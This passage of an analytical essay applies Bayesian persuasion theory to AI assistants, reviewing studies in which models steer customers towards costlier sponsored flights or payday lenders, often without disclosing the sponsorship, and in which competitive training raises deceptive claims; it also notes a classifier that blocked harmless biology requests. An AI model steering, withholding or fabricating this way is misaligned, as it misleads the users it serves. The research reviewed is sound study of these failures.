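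OpenAI's programme for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber. Its premise is that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). In April, Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that the programme was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on some security tasks. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into tiers that include Blue and Red.

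Even after verification, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for organisations that use its models through its programming interface if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Such a rule can't be completely public, because an attacker who knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

The developer's interests only partly overlap with the public's. A developer that kept a tenth of the benefit as revenue but bore all of the harm, through lawsuits and lost reputation, would value answering the verified askers at 0.089 − 0.1, which is slightly below zero, so it would refuse people the public would want it to help. The contract for corporate customers reduces this problem by shifting some of the risk to them. Under OpenAI's terms, if someone uses a customer's approved credentials in breach of the rules, the customer must cover the costs of third-party claims, without the usual limits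 on its liability, unless it is legally barred from agreeing to do so. Large companies can accept those terms more easily than a student who looks for software flaws as a hobby.

A check also changes what the developer should do for people who don't pass it. In the example, 9.9 honest and 0.95 malicious askers out of every 100 fail, so the malicious share among them is almost 9 percent instead of 1. Suppose a weaker model could give everyone a partial answer, worth 0.6 to an honest asker and doing 10 worth of harm in malicious hands. Without verification, that answer is worth giving, at about 0.49 per asker. Once verification exists, giving it to those who failed does more harm than good. The public gains overall, but an honest person who fails the check loses even the partial help they used to get. (This assumes that everyone applies. If many honest people don't bother, the unverified group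 stays less suspicious.)

Anthropic's biology safeguards for Fable 5 sort requests instead of people, but the same arithmetic applies to their errors. Anthropic started with a very broad classifier, which blocked many harmless requests and frustrated biologists, and later rewrote its rules to narrow it. The company argues that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, and that common rule would have kept it from every other user as well.

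### Where the theory fits badly

The developer of a real assistant doesn't know the state for certain. It can still commit to a rule, but it can persuade fewer users if the assistant can't reliably tell who is suited to the product. If the assistant judges the fit of the phone plan correctly only 80 percent of the time, the developer's best rule makes about 50 sales per 100 users instead of 60. The idea of a state is also clearer for some questions than for others. A phone plan either saves a user money or doesn't, but when someone asks whether to leave a job, there may be no fact for the assistant to reveal or conceal.

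In the basic model, the user receives one message and then acts. In a chat, they can also ask why the plan suits them, request the figures or describe a month when they used far more data. The user can check some of the assistant's answers against a phone bill, which makes those answers closer to verifiable evidence than to a bare recommendation. But questions also reveal information about the user, such as their threshold when they ask "are you at least 75 percent sure?"

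Developers write principles, collect ratings, train a model and see what it does, rather than writing disclosure rules with exact probabilities like 3/7. The flattering GPT-4o update showed that the result can surprise them. A developer might reach a manipulative rule without anyone intending it, by keeping whichever version sells more. Short tests could even lead to a more manipulative rule than the theory's best one. Suppose users are used to recommendations that are right half the time, and an experimental version recommends the phone plan to everybody. During the test every user buys, because they don't know the rule has changed. If the developer then gives that version to everyone and users work out what it does, sales fall to zero. The theory assumes users already know the rule, so it is little help in predicting what happens before they find out, and for a frequently updated product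 that period could be most of the time.

Finally, users can ask elsewhere. ChatGPT has no monopoly on the terms of a phone plan, which any other assistant can find on the phone company's website. But a second assistant lacks the user's history. If the first has two years of conversations about travel, work and money, its advice on whether the plan suits the user may be hard to match. A developer is therefore more likely to have a monopoly on knowledge of its own users than on knowledge of products. A user can weaken that monopoly by telling the second assistant the same things, but then two companies will have detailed personal information about them.

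## What tests show about models treating users differently

A model can give two users different answers because someone gains from the difference, as when a sponsor pays for sales. It can also do so because of a pattern it learned in training that benefits nobody. Bayesian persuasion describes only the differences that serve a sender, because it derives the disclosure rule from what the sender wants. A tester can help tell the two causes apart by changing who gains and checking whether the answers change.

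### Flights from sponsoring airlines

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. In each trial, the researchers picked three airlines at random as sponsors and used the system prompt to ask the model to favour them, without insisting on it. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two similar flights, a sponsored one costing $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one costing $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of customer and reasoning setting, so the percentage for each combination is uncertain by up to about ten points.

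Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it usually cost over twice as much. The sponsors kept changing, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain this.

In another experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. The table gives averages across conditions for five of the newer models, and its last two columns count only replies that brought up the sponsored flight.

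| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up when the customer had chosen another | Didn't mention the sponsorship | Left out the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% | 0% |

These averages come from the paper's detailed results, which don't always match its summary. The abstract's 94% figure for how often GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored flight is the highest of four conditions. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the text gives 28% to 50%, but the detailed results give 56% to 90%.

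Wu and colleagues found that the models misled customers mainly by leaving out information. They found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. Across all models, 65% of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight didn't mention the sponsorship, and 21% left out a price. The models that left out prices were mostly weaker ones, such as GPT-3.5 (92%) and Claude 3 Haiku (87%). The prompt didn't tell the models to disclose the sponsorship or to hide it, so the omission may not have been a tactic. Either way, customers can't take a sponsorship into account if they don't know about it.

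The averages also hide large differences within a single model. Claude 4.5 Opus never recommended the sponsored flight when it used extended thinking, which means it did so about 56% of the time when it answered directly. A company also can't rely on instructing its assistant to act only in the customer's interest. Adding that instruction made most models recommend the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

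### Richer and poorer customers

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The gap was 57 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro (65% versus 8%) and only two for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Part of this gap may come from the customers' reasons for travelling rather than their wealth. The researchers signalled status through a customer's job, such as neurosurgeon or fast-food worker, but they also gave the two groups different reasons to travel. The well-off customers were going to a concert or on holiday, while the poorer ones had to deal with a landlord or a relative in need. A model might treat someone in an emergency more favourably, whatever they earn.

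A follow-up experiment separated the motives better by stating how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the website would earn, from 1% to 20% of the fare. Wu and colleagues then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × (commission rate × fare).

Here β measures how much the model responds to the burden on the customer, and γ how much it responds to the website's income, on a comparable scale. When the models reasoned before answering, β was larger than γ for 20 of the 22 models in the results. For GPT-5.1, β was 0.81 and γ was 0.35. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01. A sender maximising its income would respond strongly to the commission. Most of these models barely responded to it, though some recommended the sponsored flight so often that they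 had little room to respond. The models seem to have been following an instruction, with some allowance for the customer's budget, more than pursuing a payoff.

The resulting pattern still looks like a personalised rule. Under the theory, a sender gives worse advice to the users who are easiest to persuade. An extra $700 matters less to a neurosurgeon than to a fast-food worker, so the neurosurgeon is probably easier to persuade to spend it. A model that targets the customers most likely to accept would therefore give the neurosurgeon worse advice than the fast-food worker, but so would a model that spares the poor.

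In the phone plan example, if an assistant recommended the plan to all 30 users it suits, and to the other 70 as often as Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight (83%), only 34% of its recommendations would be right. The figure would be 46% for GPT-5.1, 54% for Gemini 3 Pro and 60% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Users follow recommendations only if at least 50% are right, so if they knew these rates they would ignore Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.1, and the developer would sell nothing. The developer's best rule recommends the plan to 43% of the users it doesn't suit, and 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more often than that. A business that used one of those 18 would be relying on customers not to know how the model behaves.

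Some models also promoted services that could harm users. In one test, ten models had instructions to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, if they believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. The user was short of money for something like rent or insulin. Nine of the models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so at most 1% of the time. The models behaved better when a sponsor offered homework help. They all solved the user's maths problem themselves, although Grok 4.1 Fast also promoted the sponsor in 47% of its answers.

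The researchers wrote the sponsorship into the prompt themselves and didn't test a live product. OpenAI says that the ads in ChatGPT don't influence its answers, so the closest real counterpart would be a travel website that writes sponsorships into its own assistant's prompt. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. Their developers have since released several more, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

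### Answers that change with how a user writes

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal reported that two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, gave different answers to people of different gender, ethnicity and age. No sponsor stood to gain from these differences. The researchers added the same new questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, starting salaries and politically charged facts, and the right answer never depended on who was asking.

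Both models' answers differed between groups in all five areas. Llama 3 answered just under half of the medical questions differently for Black and White users. This figure counts any statistically significant change in the probability of a "yes", even one too small to change the usual answer. About 5% of questions would show a significant change by chance. Kearney and colleagues also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where differences are easiest to find.

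The average effects were much smaller. The largest gap in recommended salaries was a little over $400 a year. For the yes-or-no questions, the effects of gender and ethnicity were mostly about 0.1 or less in log-odds. An effect of 0.1 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into about 52.5%.

The differences in how the models treated users look like training errors rather than attempts to steer anyone. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White ones, but were more likely to tell most non-White groups to see a doctor. Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits. On legal questions, the two models tended to have opposite biases. Older people got lower salary recommendations, and it is hard to see how Meta, which makes Llama, would earn anything from that. Users can still lose money or miss a doctor's visit because of these differences, but a theory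 about what senders want can't predict them.

The models may not have been responding to race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) reused many of the same questions but signalled who the user was in four ways: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. They sent three models, including GPT-5.2, 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about health, salaries and the law.

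In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users did better. The count was the same for men and women. A single cue differed from the majority on the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender. The choice of cue affected the answers more than the choice of group did. Changes in the answers had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the cue was the same, but only 0.66 within the same group when the cues differed.

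When Tonneau and colleagues showed the models a Black user's past conversation and asked them to guess the user's race, the models answered "Black" less than 2% of the time. This is a serious problem for the earlier study, which relied on past conversations alone, because its results may reflect something else in the conversations, such as topic, length or reading level. Most of the Black participants in the original conversations also came from Africa, so the effects of ethnicity and region are hard to separate.

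Despite this criticism, the differences could still harm users. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never predicted from African American dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' did. People who write in that dialect get the changed answers whatever the cause. The results undermine any general claim that a model favours one group, especially a claim based on a single kind of evidence.

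### What a profile or a memory changes

A developer that wanted to personalise its answers could use someone's profile and past chats instead of guessing from their writing style. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how this information affects advice from 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 user profiles. For each request, they pooled all the models' suggestions, about 20 on average, and used a language model to mark which would be useful to each user. People who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with about 84% of them.

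| What the model knew about the user | Useful suggestions included (average of 13 models) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| Past chats | 55% |
| A profile | 43% |
| Both | 40% |

This measure counts only suggestions that would help the particular user, so it doesn't penalize an assistant for rightly leaving out those that don't apply. The omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Telling the models to consider first whether the personal information was relevant helped only slightly. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it knew nothing about the user.

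The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate analysis of 200 cases in the same paper, a profile reduced the share of useful suggestions by an estimated 5.5 percentage points, far less than the 38 points in the table. The past chats were also invented, and each profile listed ten facts about the user, which may be more than a real assistant has.

Leaving out good suggestions looks like an error, since no sponsor paid for the ones that remained. Wang and colleagues also found that when a profile included a preference, the models tended to tilt towards it in answers that should have been neutral. When the researchers reversed the preference, 95% of the answers tilted the other way. This pattern is harder to classify. It can start as a by-product of training and survive because users like it, as they seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o.

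Personalisation may matter less to how people respond than these results suggest. In *Tailored to you*, a study by Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot knew nothing about them, another's remembered the previous days' chats, and a third's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. The study found no significant difference between the groups in how close people felt to the chatbot, how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it, or how much they regretted what they had told it. People in all three groups felt closer to it as the days went on.

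The differences that did appear were small and didn't all point the same way. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the instructions to personalise caused this, since the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Over the week, the rate at which people revealed personal details grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. That could matter in the longer run, since personalised rules depend on such details. But the study lasted only five days and the chatbot had nothing to sell, so the study can't show how people respond when an assistant uses information about them on behalf of a sponsor.

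### Whether the steering works

A biased recommendation earns a sponsor nothing if users ignore it. For *Ads That Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation and worked a matching product into its answers. They gave 179 people tasks such as planning a weekend away, without telling them beforehand that the chatbot might advertise. Each person used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads.

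Participants rated GPT-4o as more helpful with ads than without them. They viewed the products 19.1% more positively when GPT-4o advertised them without a label than in any other condition. GPT-3.5 advertised more clumsily, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson". Only 51.7% of participants noticed the ad labels and only two people clicked on them, which limited how much the labels helped.

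According to the full paper, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 26 participants raised manipulation as a problem. Others didn't realise they had seen advertising. One noticed Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular, and so had no reason to discount the recommendation. The study is limited because each of its six groups had only about 30 people, and it measured opinions of the products, not purchases.

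*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the vocabulary of Bayesian persuasion. One model, the sender, tried to increase another model's support for a claim. The receiver's support was measured on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive sender, moved a small Llama model by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. Training a much smaller sender by rewarding it for successful persuasion raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The training also improved its results against most of the other receivers tested, so it hadn't simply found a weakness in one of them.

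These results are better evidence about the receivers than about disclosure rules, because the sender committed to no rule and had no private facts about the claim. A receiver that reasoned correctly wouldn't have moved towards the claim on average. DeepSeek-R1 moved a Mistral model by 1.48 points with a single message, over six times as far as it moved the Llama model. The gains seem to depend heavily on how gullible the receiver is, and people may be more or less gullible than these models. Forty-five people who reviewed transcripts of the exchanges for Cheng and You generally found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade the reviewers themselves.

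Larger experiments have tested how well models persuade people, mostly about politics. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. But Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five models in the flight table to recommend the more expensive flight, so a model's ability to persuade doesn't predict how readily it will favour a sponsor.

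Tailoring the argument to the person seems to add little. Argyle (2025) found that AI messages changed people's attitudes, but that customised messages and interactive conversations weren't much more persuasive than a single generic message. This offers only limited reassurance about personalised disclosure, because the developer in the phone plan example gains by choosing which users get a recommendation, not by wording it differently for each user.

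A sponsor has an easier task than a political campaign. Someone who asks for a flight to Mumbai probably has no view yet on which airline to use and is about to choose one. The assistant only has to affect what that person books in the next few minutes, whereas a campaign has to change a belief for weeks.

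## What competition between AI providers changes

The developer in the phone plan example keeps all the benefit of its information because users have no other adviser. A second assistant could tell users what the first one left out, or attract them by giving better advice. Whether either happens depends on what information the second assistant has and how its developer earns money.

### When rivals reveal what one sender would hide

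In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition between senders can increase or decrease how much they reveal. Competing senders are sure to reveal no less than colluding ones only if each can independently add any further information to what the others have disclosed.

Neither sender can in the following example. Suppose a plan suits a user only if its call terms and its data terms both fit. Each has an independent 50% chance of fitting, and the user buys if the plan is at least 75% likely to suit them. One assistant knows whether the call terms fit, and another knows whether the data terms fit. Neither can raise the probability that the plan suits the user above 50% by itself, so if one stays silent, the other can't make a sale and may as well stay silent too. If the two assistants colluded, they would pool what they know and sell to a third of users.

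*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), a companion paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, covers senders who can each reveal anything. No sender can take back what another has revealed, so an outcome lasts only if no sender would gain by revealing more. Gentzkow and Kamenica test for this with each sender's concave closure, the lowest concave function that lies on or above the sender's payoff graph. An outcome is an equilibrium if each sender's payoff equals its concave closure at every posterior belief the outcome produces.

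Suppose users with a threshold of 0.5 consult two assistants about the phone plan. The first assistant's developer earns a fee if the user buys, and the second's earns one if the user doesn't. The first developer's graph touches its closure at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, while the second's touches its closure below 0.5 and at 1. The only posteriors at which both graphs touch their closures are 0 and 1, so together the assistants reveal everything. If the first assistant used the 60-sale rule, the second would gain by warning the buyers whom the plan doesn't suit.

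If both developers earn a fee when the user buys, the two graphs are identical and the 60-sale rule passes the test. Full disclosure also passes, because if both assistants reveal everything, neither can undo it alone. Rivals with the same interests may therefore be honest, but competition doesn't guarantee it.

A receiver generally learns more when there are more senders. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), Au and Kawai study senders who each disclose the quality of their own proposal and compete for a receiver to choose it. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. In a laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye also found that two senders who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did.

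### One user and several misaligned providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a user can get the benefits of an aligned assistant when every available assistant is misaligned. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which determines how its model replies at every point in a conversation. The user learns what the rules are like, decides how to use the models, and then acts. Each provider cares about what the user does, even if the user consulted another provider's model.

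Their leading case is a doctor who uses assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each assistant prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drug. For example, suppose there are two drugs, each equally likely to be right for a patient. The right drug is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Both assistants know which is right and value the patient's health as the doctor does, but each also gains 3 when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

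With only one assistant, a doctor who is indifferent between the drugs might prescribe the sponsor's. If so, the assistant does best by revealing nothing, and the doctor is right half the time. The assistant's payoff is then 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, compared with 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 under full disclosure.

With two assistants, the doctor always prescribes one of the sponsored drugs, so the assistants' payoffs add up to 3 plus twice the doctor's success rate. Under full disclosure the doctor is always right, so the total is 5 and each assistant gets 2.5. If the doctor were right any less often, the total would be below 5 and at least one assistant would get less than 2.5. That assistant would gain by disclosing everything, since the doctor would then follow its advice. So the only lasting outcome is that the doctor always prescribes the right drug.

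The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's own. With every payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, there must be non-negative weights w₁ to w_k that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c − u| ≤ ε,

where U₁ to U_k are the providers' payoffs and u is the user's. In the drug example, equal weights give an exact match, apart from a constant. Collina and colleagues prove three results under this condition, each of which holds in every equilibrium.

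| What the user does | What else must hold | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every provider and responds optimally | An aligned provider could lead the user to the best action | At least what an aligned provider would give, minus 2ε |
| Reports honest estimates to every provider, then chooses with some randomness | The user's and the providers' information are substitutes | At least the best payoff that all the information allows, minus 2ε and further error terms |
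| Compares the providers, then uses only the best one | Nothing | At least what an aligned provider would give, minus 2ε |

The loss is 2ε because the weighted average can overrate the actual outcome by ε and underrate the aligned one by the same amount.

In the second result, "substitutes" means roughly that the user's facts are worth less to someone who already has the providers' facts. The user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λv), where v is its estimated value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. This randomness lowers the expected value of the user's choice by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, divided by λ. The other error terms shrink as the conversation gets longer, but the bound on them is very loose. With two actions, it guarantees estimates within 0.1 of the truth 95% of the time only after about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations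 might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The third result is closer to practice. An employer might try several assistants for a month and then sign a contract with one.

Using two assistants isn't enough if their developers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The two sides' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each side acts as though it were the only one, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence reveals just enough to get all of the innocent and half of the guilty acquitted. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. If the two sides responded to each other, the judge would always be right.

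Opposed sponsors are one way to meet the weights condition. It can also be met if developers try to serve the user's interests and their errors cancel out. Under Collina and colleagues' formula, for a choice with two actions and two states, 254 providers with independent errors would be enough to bring the simple average within 0.1 of the user's payoff with 95% probability. No market has that many independent developers, but with the right weights, fewer could achieve the same result.

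They tested this idea with language models. For 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, GPT-4.1 mini played the user under a prompt to rely on common sense, and the same model under 100 rewordings of that prompt played the providers. The best weighted combination had an average squared error 52% lower than the best single provider. For MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the average human rating stood in for the user, and the reduction was 75%, or 71% if the weights had to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single provider on the films, so the weights matter. (The user doesn't have to know them. They only have to exist.)

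Another experiment used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again matched individual people better than any single model did. These experiments show that the models' errors can partly cancel out, but they provide little evidence about sponsors, because nobody stood to gain from the models' answers. They also measure average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error.

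Finally, Collina and colleagues simulated the market in which a user picks a single provider. They included up to six providers, each starting with the rule it would use as a monopolist. Providers the user hadn't chosen then took turns offering rules that were better for both themselves and the user, until none could find such a rule. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, and in most cases it rose considerably when a second provider joined the first.

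One of their invented markets shows how strong this pressure can be. In each of three states, a compromise action gives all five providers 0.70 and the user 0.78. The user's ideal action gives the user 0.92, one provider 0.95 and the other four 0.10, with a different provider getting the 0.95 in each state. No weighting of the providers' payoffs puts the ideal action ahead in every state, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the user gets it. Yet if the states are equally likely, the providers undercut each other until the user gets the ideal action every time. Three providers then average 0.38 and the other two 0.10, so all five would have done better with the compromise.

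### Many users, and a rule for each of them

These results cover a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, by Collina and colleagues, extends them to users with different aims, each of whom picks one provider. It finds that if providers can personalise their rules, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider. This requires each provider's payoff to be roughly a sum of separate terms, each depending on one user's action. For each user, a weighted sum of the providers' terms for that user's action must also be close to the user's own payoff.

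The proof follows a user whom the market serves badly:

1. Suppose a user gets much less than an aligned provider could offer using only information that all the providers have.
2. Any provider could offer this user the aligned rule without changing its rules for anyone else. The user would switch, and no other user would act differently.
3. In equilibrium, no provider gains by doing this. Each provider's interest in this user's action is therefore served at least as well by the bad advice as by the good.
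4. Those interests, suitably weighted, add up to the user's own payoff. The user therefore can't be worse off with the bad advice, which contradicts the first step.

If the sums are only approximate, the user can lose a small amount, as before. Some providers can have completely different interests, as long as a group of them meets the condition.

A provider that must use a common rule can't make the offer in the second step, because everyone would see it. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which this restriction leaves all users uninformed. In a version with simple numbers, two rival firms are each looking for the one supplier out of 20 that can deliver on time. The right supplier is worth 1 to a firm, a wrong one 0 and doing nothing 0.1. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an uninformed firm does nothing. Two AI providers know which supplier is right. The first provider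 gets 1/3 if the first firm finds the right supplier and 2/3 if the second firm does nothing. The second provider has the opposite interests.

| Rules | Each provider gets | Each firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Common, both providers silent | 2/3 | 0.1 |
| Common, both disclose everything | 1/3 | 1 |
| Personalised | 1/3 | 1 |

If neither provider discloses the answer, neither benefits from being the only one to do so. Both firms would learn the answer and act on it, so the provider that disclosed it would gain 1/3 and lose 2/3. Disclosure by both is also an equilibrium, because a provider that stopped disclosing could not keep the firms uninformed. Common rules therefore allow a bad outcome but do not guarantee it.

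When providers can use personalised rules, which let them tell each firm something different, they no longer stay silent. The first provider can raise its own payoff from 2/3 to 1 by telling only the first firm the answer, and the second provider does the same with the second firm. Both firms then know the answer, and each provider gets half of what it got when both providers were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by Thisse and Vives, in which competing firms that can set a different price for each customer drive down their own profits.

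A monopolist that knows a user well can give them just enough information to make them buy. A rival with the same knowledge can make that user a better offer without improving its advice to anyone else. The user gains from personalisation if at least two providers know them well, but may lose from it if only one does.

Personalisation also protects existing users when a new user with unusual interests arrives. If the same rules apply to every user, the newcomer can destroy the existing users' advantages, as the thief did in the locked-account example.

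Common rules can still work under a stronger condition. Each provider's payoff must come close to a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, and every user must have positive weight in at least one provider's sum. If providers can reveal all they know, each user gets close to what an aligned provider would offer. If they can't, a provider can use its first message to ask users who they are and then give each user the rule that suits them best. Users have no reason to lie, unlike the phone plan users, who would all have chosen the strict setting.

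Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Adding models improved the match for the weaker condition. Among political groups, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest to match. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition.

The guarantee for common rules also multiplies the error by a factor that is large when no provider gives a group much weight. With a single provider, the factor for political groups was about 7 for the best model and more than 10,000 for the worst. At a factor of 7 and an error of 0.05, the guarantee would still allow a user to lose 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the factor for political groups, but for religious groups this took four or five models.

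### A bias that every provider shares

Suppose the developers of two assistants both own shares in the phone company, so each gains 1 from every sale, whichever assistant the user consulted. Both use the 60-sale rule. If one switched to full disclosure, users would move to it and make better decisions, but sales would fall from 60 to 30 per 100 users, halving that developer's income. Neither developer wants to switch, so the bias survives, as it would with a hundred such developers. Here ε is 0.75, so the theorems guarantee users a surplus of at least 0.15 − 1.5 = −1.35. That guarantee is useless, because users can always get 0 by ignoring the advice.

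The result changes if each developer earns a fee only on sales made through its own assistant. Two assistants that both use the 60-sale rule would share the users and make 30 sales each. If either recommended the plan to one fewer unsuited user, it would attract all 100 users and make 59 sales. The other would respond in the same way, and both would keep reducing their bad recommendations until they disclosed everything. Assistants with a common sponsor can therefore still give good advice if they have to win users to earn the sponsor's money.

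This outcome depends on easy switching. Suppose a rival offers full disclosure, worth 0.15 to a user, but switching lowers the user's payoff by some amount for each purchase decision. The original assistant then only has to offer 0.15 minus that amount to keep the user.

| Cost of switching | Unsuited users recommended (of 70) | Sales per 100 users | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0.15 |
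| 0.05 | 10 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 or more | 30 | 60 | 0 |

A rival that knows less about the user has a similar effect. An honest assistant that misjudges 20% of cases is worth only 0.05 to these users, like the weak free model in the earlier example. An assistant with years of their conversations could match that value and still make 50 sales, even if users could switch freely. This is why Collina and colleagues measure users' payoffs against what an aligned provider could do with shared information. If only one provider knows a user's habits, the guarantee doesn't cover advice based on them.

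Users must also be able to tell which assistant gives better advice. If they can't, a developer that becomes more honest loses sales without attracting more users.

Some biases survive even when providers compete hard for users. Suppose a frank answer about a drug dose would win any provider a subscription worth $1 but add $2 in expected legal costs. Every provider would rather lose the user than give that answer.

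### Competing for approval

In the theorems, users choose a provider by how well its advice turns out. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete on how appealing their messages are. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people, who each chose between two messages. In one training method, the model learned from the messages the majority preferred, and in the other it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

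The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen win rate | Qwen messages with harm, before and after | Llama win rate | Llama messages with harm, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
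| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, the largest change, while Llama's fell on the same task.

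The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Some changes are also small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by about three pitches in a thousand, while the untrained model's rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.5% across GPT-4o's repeated checks.

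The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The rise in harm was less consistent. When El and Zou described the simulated audience using age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

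These results don't contradict the theorems, because El and Zou's audience never learned whether a message was true. A model could win a comparison with a false claim about silicone and face no penalty later. In Collina and colleagues' market, the user knows how good each provider's advice is on average, so a provider that made up product details would lose users. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. The theorems more closely describe a developer that trains on whether customers were still satisfied a year later than one that trains on their first impressions, which is closer to El and Zou's experiment.

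### Which markets fit in late 2026

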